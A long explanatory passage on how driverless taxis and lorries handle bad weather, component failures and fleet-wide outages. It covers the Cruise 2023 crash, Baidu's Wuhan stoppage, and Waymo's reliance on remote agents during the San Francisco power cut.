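The launch shows that Waymo can serve Denver in good weather, and the tests show that it is working on driving in snow. But they don't establish that its cars can carry passengers through a snowstorm without anybody in the driver's seat. Useful evidence would include the number of driverless miles on snow-covered roads, the share of winter hours in which the service stayed open, and how often staff had to rescue a car.

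Forecasters can often predict a snowstorm a day ahead, so the operator usually has time to bring the cars in. Restarting service is harder, because snow and ice can stay on side streets for days after the main roads are clear. The operator may have to reopen streets one at a time, depending on which ones the city has ploughed, and recheck them each evening as meltwater freezes.

Ice can also make stopping unsafe. A car with its wheels locked stays put only if the gradient is less than the coefficient of friction. On smooth ice, where the coefficient is 0.1, it slides on any hill steeper than 10%. A car that pulls over on such a hill has not reached a minimal risk condition, even though its automated system worked correctly. The operator has to keep its cars off these hills from before ice forms.

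### Lorries, carts and pavement robots

Aurora, an American developer of automated lorries, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first in daylight and good weather. It later added night driving, and in early 2026 it announced that its system could operate in rain, fog and strong wind. The announcement is the company's own account of what it permits. Independent figures on how the lorries perform in fog would be better evidence.

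Some weather decisions are easier for freight, because a dispatcher can keep a loaded lorry at the terminal for a few hours without stranding anyone, though the delay costs money. But the trip between the two cities is about 240 miles (390 km), so the forecast has to be accurate for around four hours rather than the 20 minutes of a typical taxi ride. The lorry may also be far from a terminal when the weather changes.

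In fog, a driverless lorry has to slow down to suit the range of its sensors, as a Level 3 car does, but a human behind it may still be driving at 105 km/h. Leaving the motorway early is therefore safer than continuing slowly, if the lorry can locate an exit or a parking area with enough room.

Japan's first Level 4 passenger service operates more cautiously. It opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in a snowy region on the western side of the country, and uses small electric carts that travel at no more than 12 km/h on a converted railway path. The transport ministry's approval does not cover operation at night, in dense fog, or in rain or snow so heavy that the system cannot detect pedestrians.

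At that speed, a cart needs only about 3 m to stop on packed snow once its brakes are on. Stopping on the path is also much less dangerous than stopping on a motorway. The Japanese limits are public and form part of the approval, so outsiders can tell whether a given trip should have taken place. This is harder with Waymo's triggers, which are internal. But the carts' safety comes from giving up nearly everything that makes a taxi useful, and their record is weak evidence about city driving.

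Serve Robotics, which has hundreds of delivery robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, kept all of them off the pavements during the storm of 1 December. Among services with human drivers that day, DoorDash suspended deliveries in parts of the city, while Uber offered free rides worth up to $40 to and from emergency shelters.

### Is a pause a safeguard or a missing skill?

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing service in bad weather was responsible in the short term. But he argued that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He expected Waymo to need more data from those conditions, probably through a lot of driving with people supervising.

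When the Atlanta service reopened, Amy Witherite, a personal-injury lawyer, called the restart premature and said that regulators should make companies demonstrate safe performance in bad weather before they carry passengers. That demand is reasonable for weather in which a company intends to operate, but if the company promises not to operate in some conditions, the better test is whether it reliably keeps that promise.

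By this test, Waymo acted properly on 23 November 2026, when it took its cars off the street before the expected flooding, as an operator with sound operating limits should. That pause should not be treated as a failure. It is fair to criticise the pauses on 20 May and 18 November, because Waymo closed the service only after cars had got stuck. Passengers and other drivers therefore learned that the cars could not handle the conditions before the company did.

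Pausing service early, as a storm approaches, removes transport when some people need it most. A city can manage without a few hundred robotaxis as long as human drivers remain available. If driverless fleets replaced most of those drivers, even a justified pause could leave people who don't own a car unable to reach a shelter. The city and the operators would then need to plan who drives during an evacuation.

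Pauses also complicate safety comparisons with human drivers. A fleet that waits out the worst storms will have a lower crash rate per mile than if it kept driving, while many human drivers drive through them. A fair comparison would use human crash rates from the same streets in the same weather and report lost hours of service as well as crashes.

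## What happens when a driverless vehicle or its fleet malfunctions?

Unlike most storms, a computer failure in a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h gives the fleet manager no warning. A Level 4 vehicle has to handle the fault with whatever systems still work, and people usually get involved only after the vehicle has stopped.

Many electronic systems in ordinary cars are fail-safe, meaning they switch off when they detect a fault in themselves. Steering assistance can do this because the driver can still steer. A driverless taxi that switched off its steering would run off the road at the next bend, so its essential systems have to be fail-operational, meaning they still work well enough after a fault to bring the taxi to a safe stop.

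### Backups in place of a driver

A backup helps only if the vehicle detects the fault in time. Its computers exchange a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and if one computer's signal stops, another takes over. But a faulty computer can keep sending heartbeats while producing wrong answers, so engineers have two processors do the same calculation and compare the results. A disagreement reveals a fault but doesn't show which processor is wrong. With three processors, the system can follow the majority. For brakes and steering, a simple check is to compare each command with the movement that follows.

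On the motorway bend described earlier, the vehicle would have about a second to detect a steering failure, switch to the backup and start steering again.

Waymo's *Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Waymo's cars also have a second braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller, and independent power sources for the critical systems. The table shows typical backup arrangements in Level 4 vehicles, though designs differ.

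| What fails | Typical backup | What the vehicle can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One of several cameras or lidars | Other sensors with overlapping views | Drive more slowly and avoid turns that need the lost view |
| Main computer | Second computer, often with simpler software | Follow a short path to a stop |
| Main brake actuator | Second actuator | Stop, perhaps less sharply |
| One steering motor | Second motor or set of windings | Steer, perhaps with less force |
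| Main low-voltage supply | Separate battery | Power the essential systems long enough to stop |

Engineers call these reduced forms of driving degraded modes. Some last for the rest of the trip, others only a few seconds. For instance, the main computer may continually send the backup computer an updated path to a safe stop, which the backup can follow if the main computer fails. That path soon goes out of date because other vehicles move, but a backup with its own sensors can react to them and so has more time to find a good place to stop.

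### Broken parts and inadequate designs

Two international standards address different kinds of hazards. ISO 26262 (2018) covers those caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a frozen computer or a brake controller with a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers those that arise when a system works as built but can't handle the situation.

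Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or other people could prevent it. In a conventional car, the rating is lower if the driver can avoid harm by braking or steering. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't brake or steer, so the rating rises and the design has to meet stricter requirements. In the strictest class, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

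The Waymo car that detected floodwater in San Antonio but only slowed down is one example of the problems ISO 21448 covers. Another came in December 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to more than 137,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a junction where everybody stops and takes turns. Many of them froze instead, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. A backup computer running the same software would have made the same decision.

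### What a shared cause does to a backup

Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that a car's main brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours of driving and its backup is equally reliable. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, one main controller fails per day on average. If failures are independent, the chance that a given car loses both controllers in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

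| Arrangement | Chance of losing all braking control in an hour | Frequency in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1 in 10,000 | Once a day |
| One independent backup | 1 in 100 million | Once in 27 years |
| Two independent backups | 1 in a trillion | Once in about 270,000 years |
| Two backups, but 1% of failures disable all three controllers | 1 in a million | Once in 100 days |

In the last row, one cause in a hundred, perhaps a leak in a shared cooling system, disables everything at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *p* is the chance that one controller fails in an hour and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing all *n* controllers is about

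((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp.

Adding controllers reduces the chance that they all fail independently, but not the chance that a common cause disables them all. If 1% of failures had a common cause (β = 1%), a tenth controller would be almost useless. If every failure had a common cause, three controllers would be no better than one.

Engineers can easily overlook identical software as a common cause of failure. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the main and backup navigation units ran the same program, and the same error shut them down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket broke up soon afterwards.

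Writing different software for the backup reduces this risk, but by less than it would if the two programs failed independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance, probably because different people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

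A backup can also fail unnoticed long before anyone needs it. If a fleet tested its backup controllers only once every 1,000 hours, about 5% of them would be broken at any given time, and the chance of a vehicle losing both its main and backup controllers in an hour would rise from one in 100 million to about one in 200,000. Vehicles therefore have to test their backups regularly, for example before each day's work.

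Independent breakdowns in a fleet are spread over days and streets, so a small team can deal with them. But cars in one fleet usually share software, maps, servers and a mobile network, and a fault in any of these can affect many cars at once. If 400 cars each had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking down in a given hour, the operator would expect one breakdown about every 25 hours. If 100 of them stopped on the same evening, they would almost certainly have a shared cause.

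### Where should a faulty vehicle stop?

A vehicle that can still steer and brake has three main options.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The vehicle can no longer steer or perceive its surroundings reliably | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes and enough sensors still work, and there is somewhere to go | The vehicle hits something while changing lanes or leaving the road |
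| Finish the trip or return to the depot | The fault is minor and the remaining systems can cope with a second one | Another part fails on the way |

Stopping in the lane leaves less time for a second failure than pulling over does, but it leaves the vehicle in traffic. Suppose the remaining brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours and pulling over takes 25 seconds longer than stopping in the lane. The controller's chance of failing in those 25 seconds is about one in 1.4 million. Even if the chance of a serious rear-end collision after stopping in the lane were only one in 10,000, it would be about 140 times higher. On a fast road, therefore, a vehicle with a working backup should usually pull over.

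Driving for another 20 minutes raises the chance of a second brake failure to about one in 30,000. Driving on may be acceptable on quiet streets after a rear camera fails, but it is harder to justify if only one brake controller is left. Other faults rule out a long trip regardless of the backups. For example, a vehicle with a burning battery has to stop and let its passengers out.

All these calculations assume that the vehicle correctly recognises what has gone wrong. A car in San Francisco failed to do this and seriously injured a pedestrian with a manoeuvre meant to reduce the danger.

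### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody inside. It braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

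Cruise said in its recall report to NHTSA that November that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After some collisions, the software moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. That is sensible after a light scrape with another car, but dangerous when somebody is under the vehicle. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the crash for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It found that the woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to one of the car's side cameras from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

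The Cruise crash therefore falls mainly under ISO 21448. The car could still steer, brake and record the scene, but its software misinterpreted the collision. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a simple strategy of reaching a minimal risk condition is inadequate in situations this complex. He also criticises Cruise for having its cars move so readily after a collision.

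One remedy is to keep the car still after any collision until a person has checked around and underneath it, but on a motorway this would leave it exposed to traffic after every minor bump. A narrower rule would keep it still whenever it had recently detected a pedestrian or cyclist nearby and could no longer locate them. This rule would have applied in San Francisco, but it works only if the car has detected the person.

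Similar accidents have happened since. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a robotaxi run by the company Hello in Zhuzhou did not stop immediately after a collision in November 2025. The following month, a pedestrian ended up under one of Hello's vehicles, and the company suspended the service. The article doesn't describe what the automated system did in either case, so the accidents may have had different causes.

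### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

The largest stoppage attributed to a system failure happened in Wuhan, China, where the internet company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the scene.

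Police did not give an exact number of stopped cars in their notice. The commonly cited figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video, as reported in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, puts the number at 80 to 100. Baidu had about 400 driverless cars in the city, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). If these figures are right, roughly a quarter of the fleet stopped.

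It made matters worse that some cars stopped in the middle lanes of a ring road, an elevated urban motorway without traffic lights, where other vehicles passed them on both sides (Associated Press report in The Republic, 2026). Gizmodo's *Getting stuck inside a glitching robotaxi is a whole new thing* (2026) contrasts this with the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars were at least moving slowly before they stopped at junctions.

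Some passengers reached support much faster than others. One car stopped after turning a corner and displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another passenger was in a car with two friends for about 90 minutes. The car stopped four or five times before parking at a junction, and she needed half an hour to reach customer service, according to TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* (2026), which relays an interview by Wired magazine.

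A man named Lu was stuck on the elevated Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that his calls for help kept getting cut off. Some time after 10 pm, when he had been stuck for nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder. He still did not dare to get out because he had nowhere to walk, and he left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm. These times are approximate, since they imply his car stopped well before police received the first report.

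#### The cause

Police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding and said they were still investigating. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained what went wrong or what it had changed.

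The most common explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered this more likely than a failure of the driving software, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Automated messages and customer service agents also told passengers there was a network problem. The July commentary states as fact that a lost cloud connection triggered the stops, but gives no source. People in the industry told another Chinese outlet that an automatic safety check had probably stopped the cars.

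These explanations are compatible, because a lost connection could have triggered a safety check, but none is confirmed. Customer service agents may have repeated a standard message, and at least one car's screen showed a problem with the driving system instead. A bad software update or map could also affect many cars at once. FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had already suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault.

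According to the passengers' accounts, Lu's car drove to the hard shoulder after standing still for a long time, so its steering and brakes had not failed permanently. A software, data or communications problem fits this better than broken hardware, at least for that car. The car's later recovery also raises the question of why it did not pull over at the start.

If a lost connection caused the outage, it combined both kinds of problem described earlier, because the communications system malfunctioned and the cars didn't respond adequately for a busy ring road. Level 4 vehicles should be able to pull over without remote help, and a Chinese draft standard completed in June 2026 requires them to handle such failures with their onboard systems, according to 凤凰网. One car stopping in its lane on a quiet street may be tolerable, but 100 cars doing so at once can block a city's main roads.

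#### Were there collisions?

Police said that nobody was hurt. Videos on social media, including dashcam footage that a Wired reporter posted, showed that vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind. The July commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports some collisions but no injuries.

The official notice did not mention these crashes, and no public source gives a reliable count of them. Police issued the notice in the early hours of 1 April, when minor injuries such as a stiff neck might not yet have come to light. It is therefore safer to say that no injuries were reported than that nobody was hurt. The crashes also show that traffic could hit these cars after they had stopped, so many of them had not reached a safe place.

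#### The return to service

Apollo Go's customer service initially told a reporter that operations had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that it had suspended service throughout Wuhan. The suspension lasted about four months. The Straits Times reported that residents saw the cars on the roads again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could order rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In one of them, users later complained that no car accepted their orders.

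Restarting service in quieter suburban districts first limits the damage if the fault returns, and a safety driver can move a stopped car immediately. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Baidu has fixed the underlying problem. On 18 August, the service updated its terms to list network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

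### The work that remains after a stop

A stopped vehicle may meet the definition of a minimal risk condition and still need several people to deal with it. On a fast road, police first have to protect it from traffic by closing the lane or parking a patrol car behind it. Then they help the passengers out. Passengers who can open the door may still be safer inside until the traffic has stopped, and somebody at the scene has to decide when they should get out.

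Rescuers also have to make sure the vehicle won't start moving again while they are beside it. They can ask the driver of a conventional car to switch it off, but with an empty robotaxi they need to reach the operator or know how to disable the automation themselves. Police in Austin, Texas, have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact the company's support staff, according to GSMinfo.

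Once the scene is safe, the operator can try to restart the system. If that fails, a trained employee may be able to drive the vehicle away, provided it has manual controls and its steering and brakes work. Otherwise a crew has to tow it. Many electric cars have to travel on a flatbed lorry, because towing them with the driven wheels on the road can damage the motor. The crew may also have to release an electric parking brake that has lost power. Mechanics have to find the fault before the vehicle carries passengers again.

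The fullest figures on stopped vehicles come from the power cut in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 cars from the roads manually. Because one car can stop more than once, these figures do not show what share of cars needed a crew. They suggest that most stops ended without one, even though remote staff were overloaded (see the next section).

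Even a short stop can matter if the car blocks emergency crews. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the power cut, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes moving another. San Francisco's emergency management department records dozens of robotaxi incidents even in a normal month, though these include cars entering cycle lanes as well as blockages. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

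These figures cover one extraordinary day and a mixture of complaints, so they cannot be used to estimate how often driverless vehicles break down. Useful data would include the number of immobilised vehicles per million miles, how long each one blocked the road, and the share that needed a crew. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that operators report immobilisations, which would provide some of this data.

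Failures with a shared cause also make it hard to decide how many recovery crews a fleet needs. Suppose each of 400 cars drives ten hours a day and needs a crew once every 1,000 hours of driving. The operator can expect four call-outs a day, which two crews could easily handle. If 100 cars stop at once and each takes a crew half an hour, including travel, the same two crews need 25 hours. Clearing the roads within two hours would take 25 crews, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

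No operator is likely to keep that many crews on standby, so police, firefighters and other city workers do part of the job, as they did in Wuhan and San Francisco. The operator can reduce the burden by designing cars that pull over without help and by updating software in a few cars at a time, so a faulty update does not reach the whole fleet. It can also train other employees to move cars in an emergency and agree with the city in advance on who will clear which roads.

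## How much do driverless vehicles rely on remote staff?

When a driverless vehicle stops because its software can't determine what to do, remote staff can often get it moving again without sending a crew. Operators describe this help as occasional advice, but the main American companies don't publish how often their vehicles need it, so outsiders can't check that it is occasional.

The most detailed public account comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who sent questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Interiano (2026) answered for the lorry developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and executives of May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also wrote letters. Markey's office compares the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies had good reason to make their vehicles sound independent, and the senator was arguing for stricter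 rules, so the procedures and numbers in the letters are better evidence than either side's conclusions.

### From the vehicle's question to its answer

Suppose a van is blocking a Waymo car's lane, and the car's automated driving system (ADS) can't determine whether the van is parked or about to move. The ADS requests remote assistance, which it may do even when it could confidently proceed, according to Waymo's letter. Software then assigns the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle.

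The ADS stays in control of the car while it waits. If the van pulls away, the car drives on and no longer needs an answer. Waymo told the senator that the vast majority of requests end this way, before an agent replies. In the remaining cases, the agent studies the scene and answers a question or proposes a path. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent then returns to a shared pool that handles requests from any car in the fleet.

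The car checks a remote agent's proposal against what its sensors detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, and the agent proposed that it rejoin the road.

This example may help explain the dispute over the Atlanta flood. A passenger said that an agent had twice reversed her car out of the water, but Waymo denied that its staff can drive. An agent could have proposed the manoeuvre while the ADS controlled the wheels, which would feel the same to a passenger as an agent driving.

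Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet, but they too give guidance only when a vehicle requests it. Remote assistance is therefore a poor defence against mistakes that the ADS has not detected. For example, if the software classifies a flooded dip as a shallow puddle, nothing prompts the car to request help.

Remote staff do more after a crash. Waymo's Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car braked but still struck a student. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

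### Advice, nudges and direct control

Of the seven companies, all but Tesla told the senator that their staff do not drive the vehicles. The table combines the companies' letters with figures that some of them later gave the senator's staff. Latency here is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent, excluding the agent's thinking time.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way latency | What the vehicle should do if the link fails or nobody answers |
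|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; an unused tool could also move a stopped car at 2 mph (3 km/h) | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, and drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) as a last resort | Not disclosed | Not stated in its letter |
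| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed | Make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Reach a minimal risk condition by itself, for example by pulling over |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not stated in its letter |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | Move to or stay in a safe position and stop |
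| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Come to a safe state |

Waymo developed its 2 mph tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at a fixed steering angle, just far enough to leave the lane. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It is debatable whether using it counts as driving. The agent would decide when the car moved and in which direction, but the task is narrow and the car would already have stopped.

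Tesla's staff can go much further and take direct control of the car, but only if every other remedy has failed, the car is moving at 2 mph or less when they start, and the ADS grants access. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services. Under the SAE definitions explained earlier, the car can still be Level 4, provided that it can reach a minimal risk condition without the remote driver.

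Latency matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in that time, so by the time the remote driver saw a child step off the kerb, the car would already be 1.3 m closer. The command to brake would then take more time to reach the car. Tesla checks the connection quality before the car accepts commands, but the company gave the senator no latency figures.

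The senator's concern about distance is weaker when remote staff are giving advice. He objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines have two-thirds more latency than those in the United States. The difference is a tenth of a second each way, in an exchange that takes several seconds, and many of the cars are standing still. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and points out that its two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart.

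Remote guidance is harder when the car is moving. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 m during a half-second delay, the worst that May Mobility reported, so a suggested path can be out of date when it arrives. The companies therefore insist that the ADS must check every suggestion against its own sensors. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the agent's view was outdated.

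Markey's staff read the plans for a lost connection as an admission that the vehicles depend on remote help. Motional says it stops a disconnected vehicle out of caution and to keep track of its fleet. These accounts are compatible. If the designs work, a vehicle can stop safely without the link, but it may not be able to finish the trip. During the Wuhan outage, some cars stopped in the middle lanes of an urban motorway. If a lost connection caused the outage, it casts doubt on whether disconnected vehicles can be relied on to stop safely.

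The companies also described encryption and login checks for the remote link, which the next section examines.

### What staffing numbers can reveal

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often remote staff intervene. Most treated the figure as a trade secret. May Mobility added that companies measure it differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a weak indicator of performance, because its cars resolve most of them unaided.

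That is a fair objection to counting every request, but not to counting only the requests that an agent answered, or those in which the answer changed what the car did. The senator had also asked for this second figure.

Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026, because its vehicles got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This suggests progress on one type of problem, but the total number of remote interactions is unknown and could have risen or fallen.

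Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per agent was lower, because some of the fleet was always parked or charging.

These numbers set a rough upper limit on how often agents could have answered requests. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, which is an assumption, 70 agents working without pause can give 8,400 answers an hour, or at most one for every 2.8 miles driven.

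The limit changes a lot with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Agent's time per answer | Miles per answer if agents are always busy | Miles per answer if agents are busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 45 |

Requests arrive unevenly, so no service could keep its agents busy all the time without making cars queue. The real rate of requests was therefore probably well below the limit, and could have been a hundred times below it if Waymo keeps most of its agents in reserve for bad days. One person can't guide 43 cars at once, so the staffing level rules out constant remote guidance, but it doesn't show whether a car needs an answer every five miles or every 500.

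The ratio also dates from February. By November, Waymo's driverless fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In February the company was giving about 400,000 rides a week across all its cities. In September it completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone, as Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from state data. With the same 70 agents, there would now be 64 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may have hired more. Waymo expects staffing to change as its cars need less help per mile.

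Cruise is the only large American operator to have said how often its cars needed remote help. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reported that rate and a staffing level of about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Cruise's chief executive said its cars were receiving assistance 2–4% of the time. General Motors has since closed the robotaxi business, and the technology these figures describe is now three years old, but they are still a useful check on the calculation for Waymo. Waymo's staff could handle one request every four to five miles if each took 30 seconds to answer, so the staffing numbers alone aren't proof that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did, though its lower number of agents per car suggests that they do.

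### The San Francisco power cut

An average is a poor guide to a day when hundreds of cars need help at once, as happened on 20 December 2025. The substation fire mentioned in the previous section cut power to almost a third of San Francisco that day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on 20 December. The cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that they could go, a precaution from the early days of the service. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that the cars wait at the junction until an agent has dealt with the request. This works when an agent replies within seconds, but that day the requests piled up and some cars stood at junctions in heavy traffic.

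*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and also represents the views of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. The following timeline draws on both filings.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic signals fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
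| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Crews set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of them |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called Waymo about that car is still on hold |
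| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of robotaxi problems |

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to clear the cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

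The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many cases, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

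The previous section's figure of nearly 1,600 stops comes from Waymo's filing. The company counted 1,593 stops between noon and 11 pm, when 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

The two sides differ more over the effect on emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed crews. The known cases are few, but three blocked emergency responses in one afternoon are serious even in a city of that size, because a 40-minute delay can kill a patient.

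#### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple model shows how quickly such a system can overload. Suppose 800 moving cars each meet 30 dark traffic signals an hour and ask for confirmation at half of them. That makes 12,000 requests an hour, but 70 agents who take 30 seconds per request can answer only 8,400. If requests continued at that rate, 3,600 would be waiting after an hour, and a new request would wait about 26 minutes for an agent.

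In reality, a waiting car meets no more signals, so the queue stops growing once enough cars have stopped. Each moving car sends 15 requests an hour, so agents who can answer 8,400 requests an hour can keep only 560 cars moving. The other 240 would be stationary at any moment, each for a little under two minutes. If half the agents were busy with other cities, 520 cars would be stationary, for about seven minutes each. The stationary cars would also block junctions, holding up other traffic and one another.

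The actual number of dark signals was far smaller than in this model. Even if Waymo's cars had crossed all 7,000 between noon and 6 pm and requested help at every one, ten agents spending 30 seconds on each request could have handled the average load. So the backlog must also have had other causes. Requests may have come in bursts, taken longer to answer in chaotic traffic or needed agents with a particular certificate. Cars stuck in the jams may also have sent other kinds of requests. Waymo hasn't published the data that would show which of these mattered.

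In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and that these can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Agents have to free these cars in the right order, and a system that treats each car separately may direct them first to one that is still blocked.

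Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who criticised Cruise, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since Waymo noticed dark signals at noon but kept its service open for almost six hours. The cars' design also contributed, because they were built to wait in the road for an answer.

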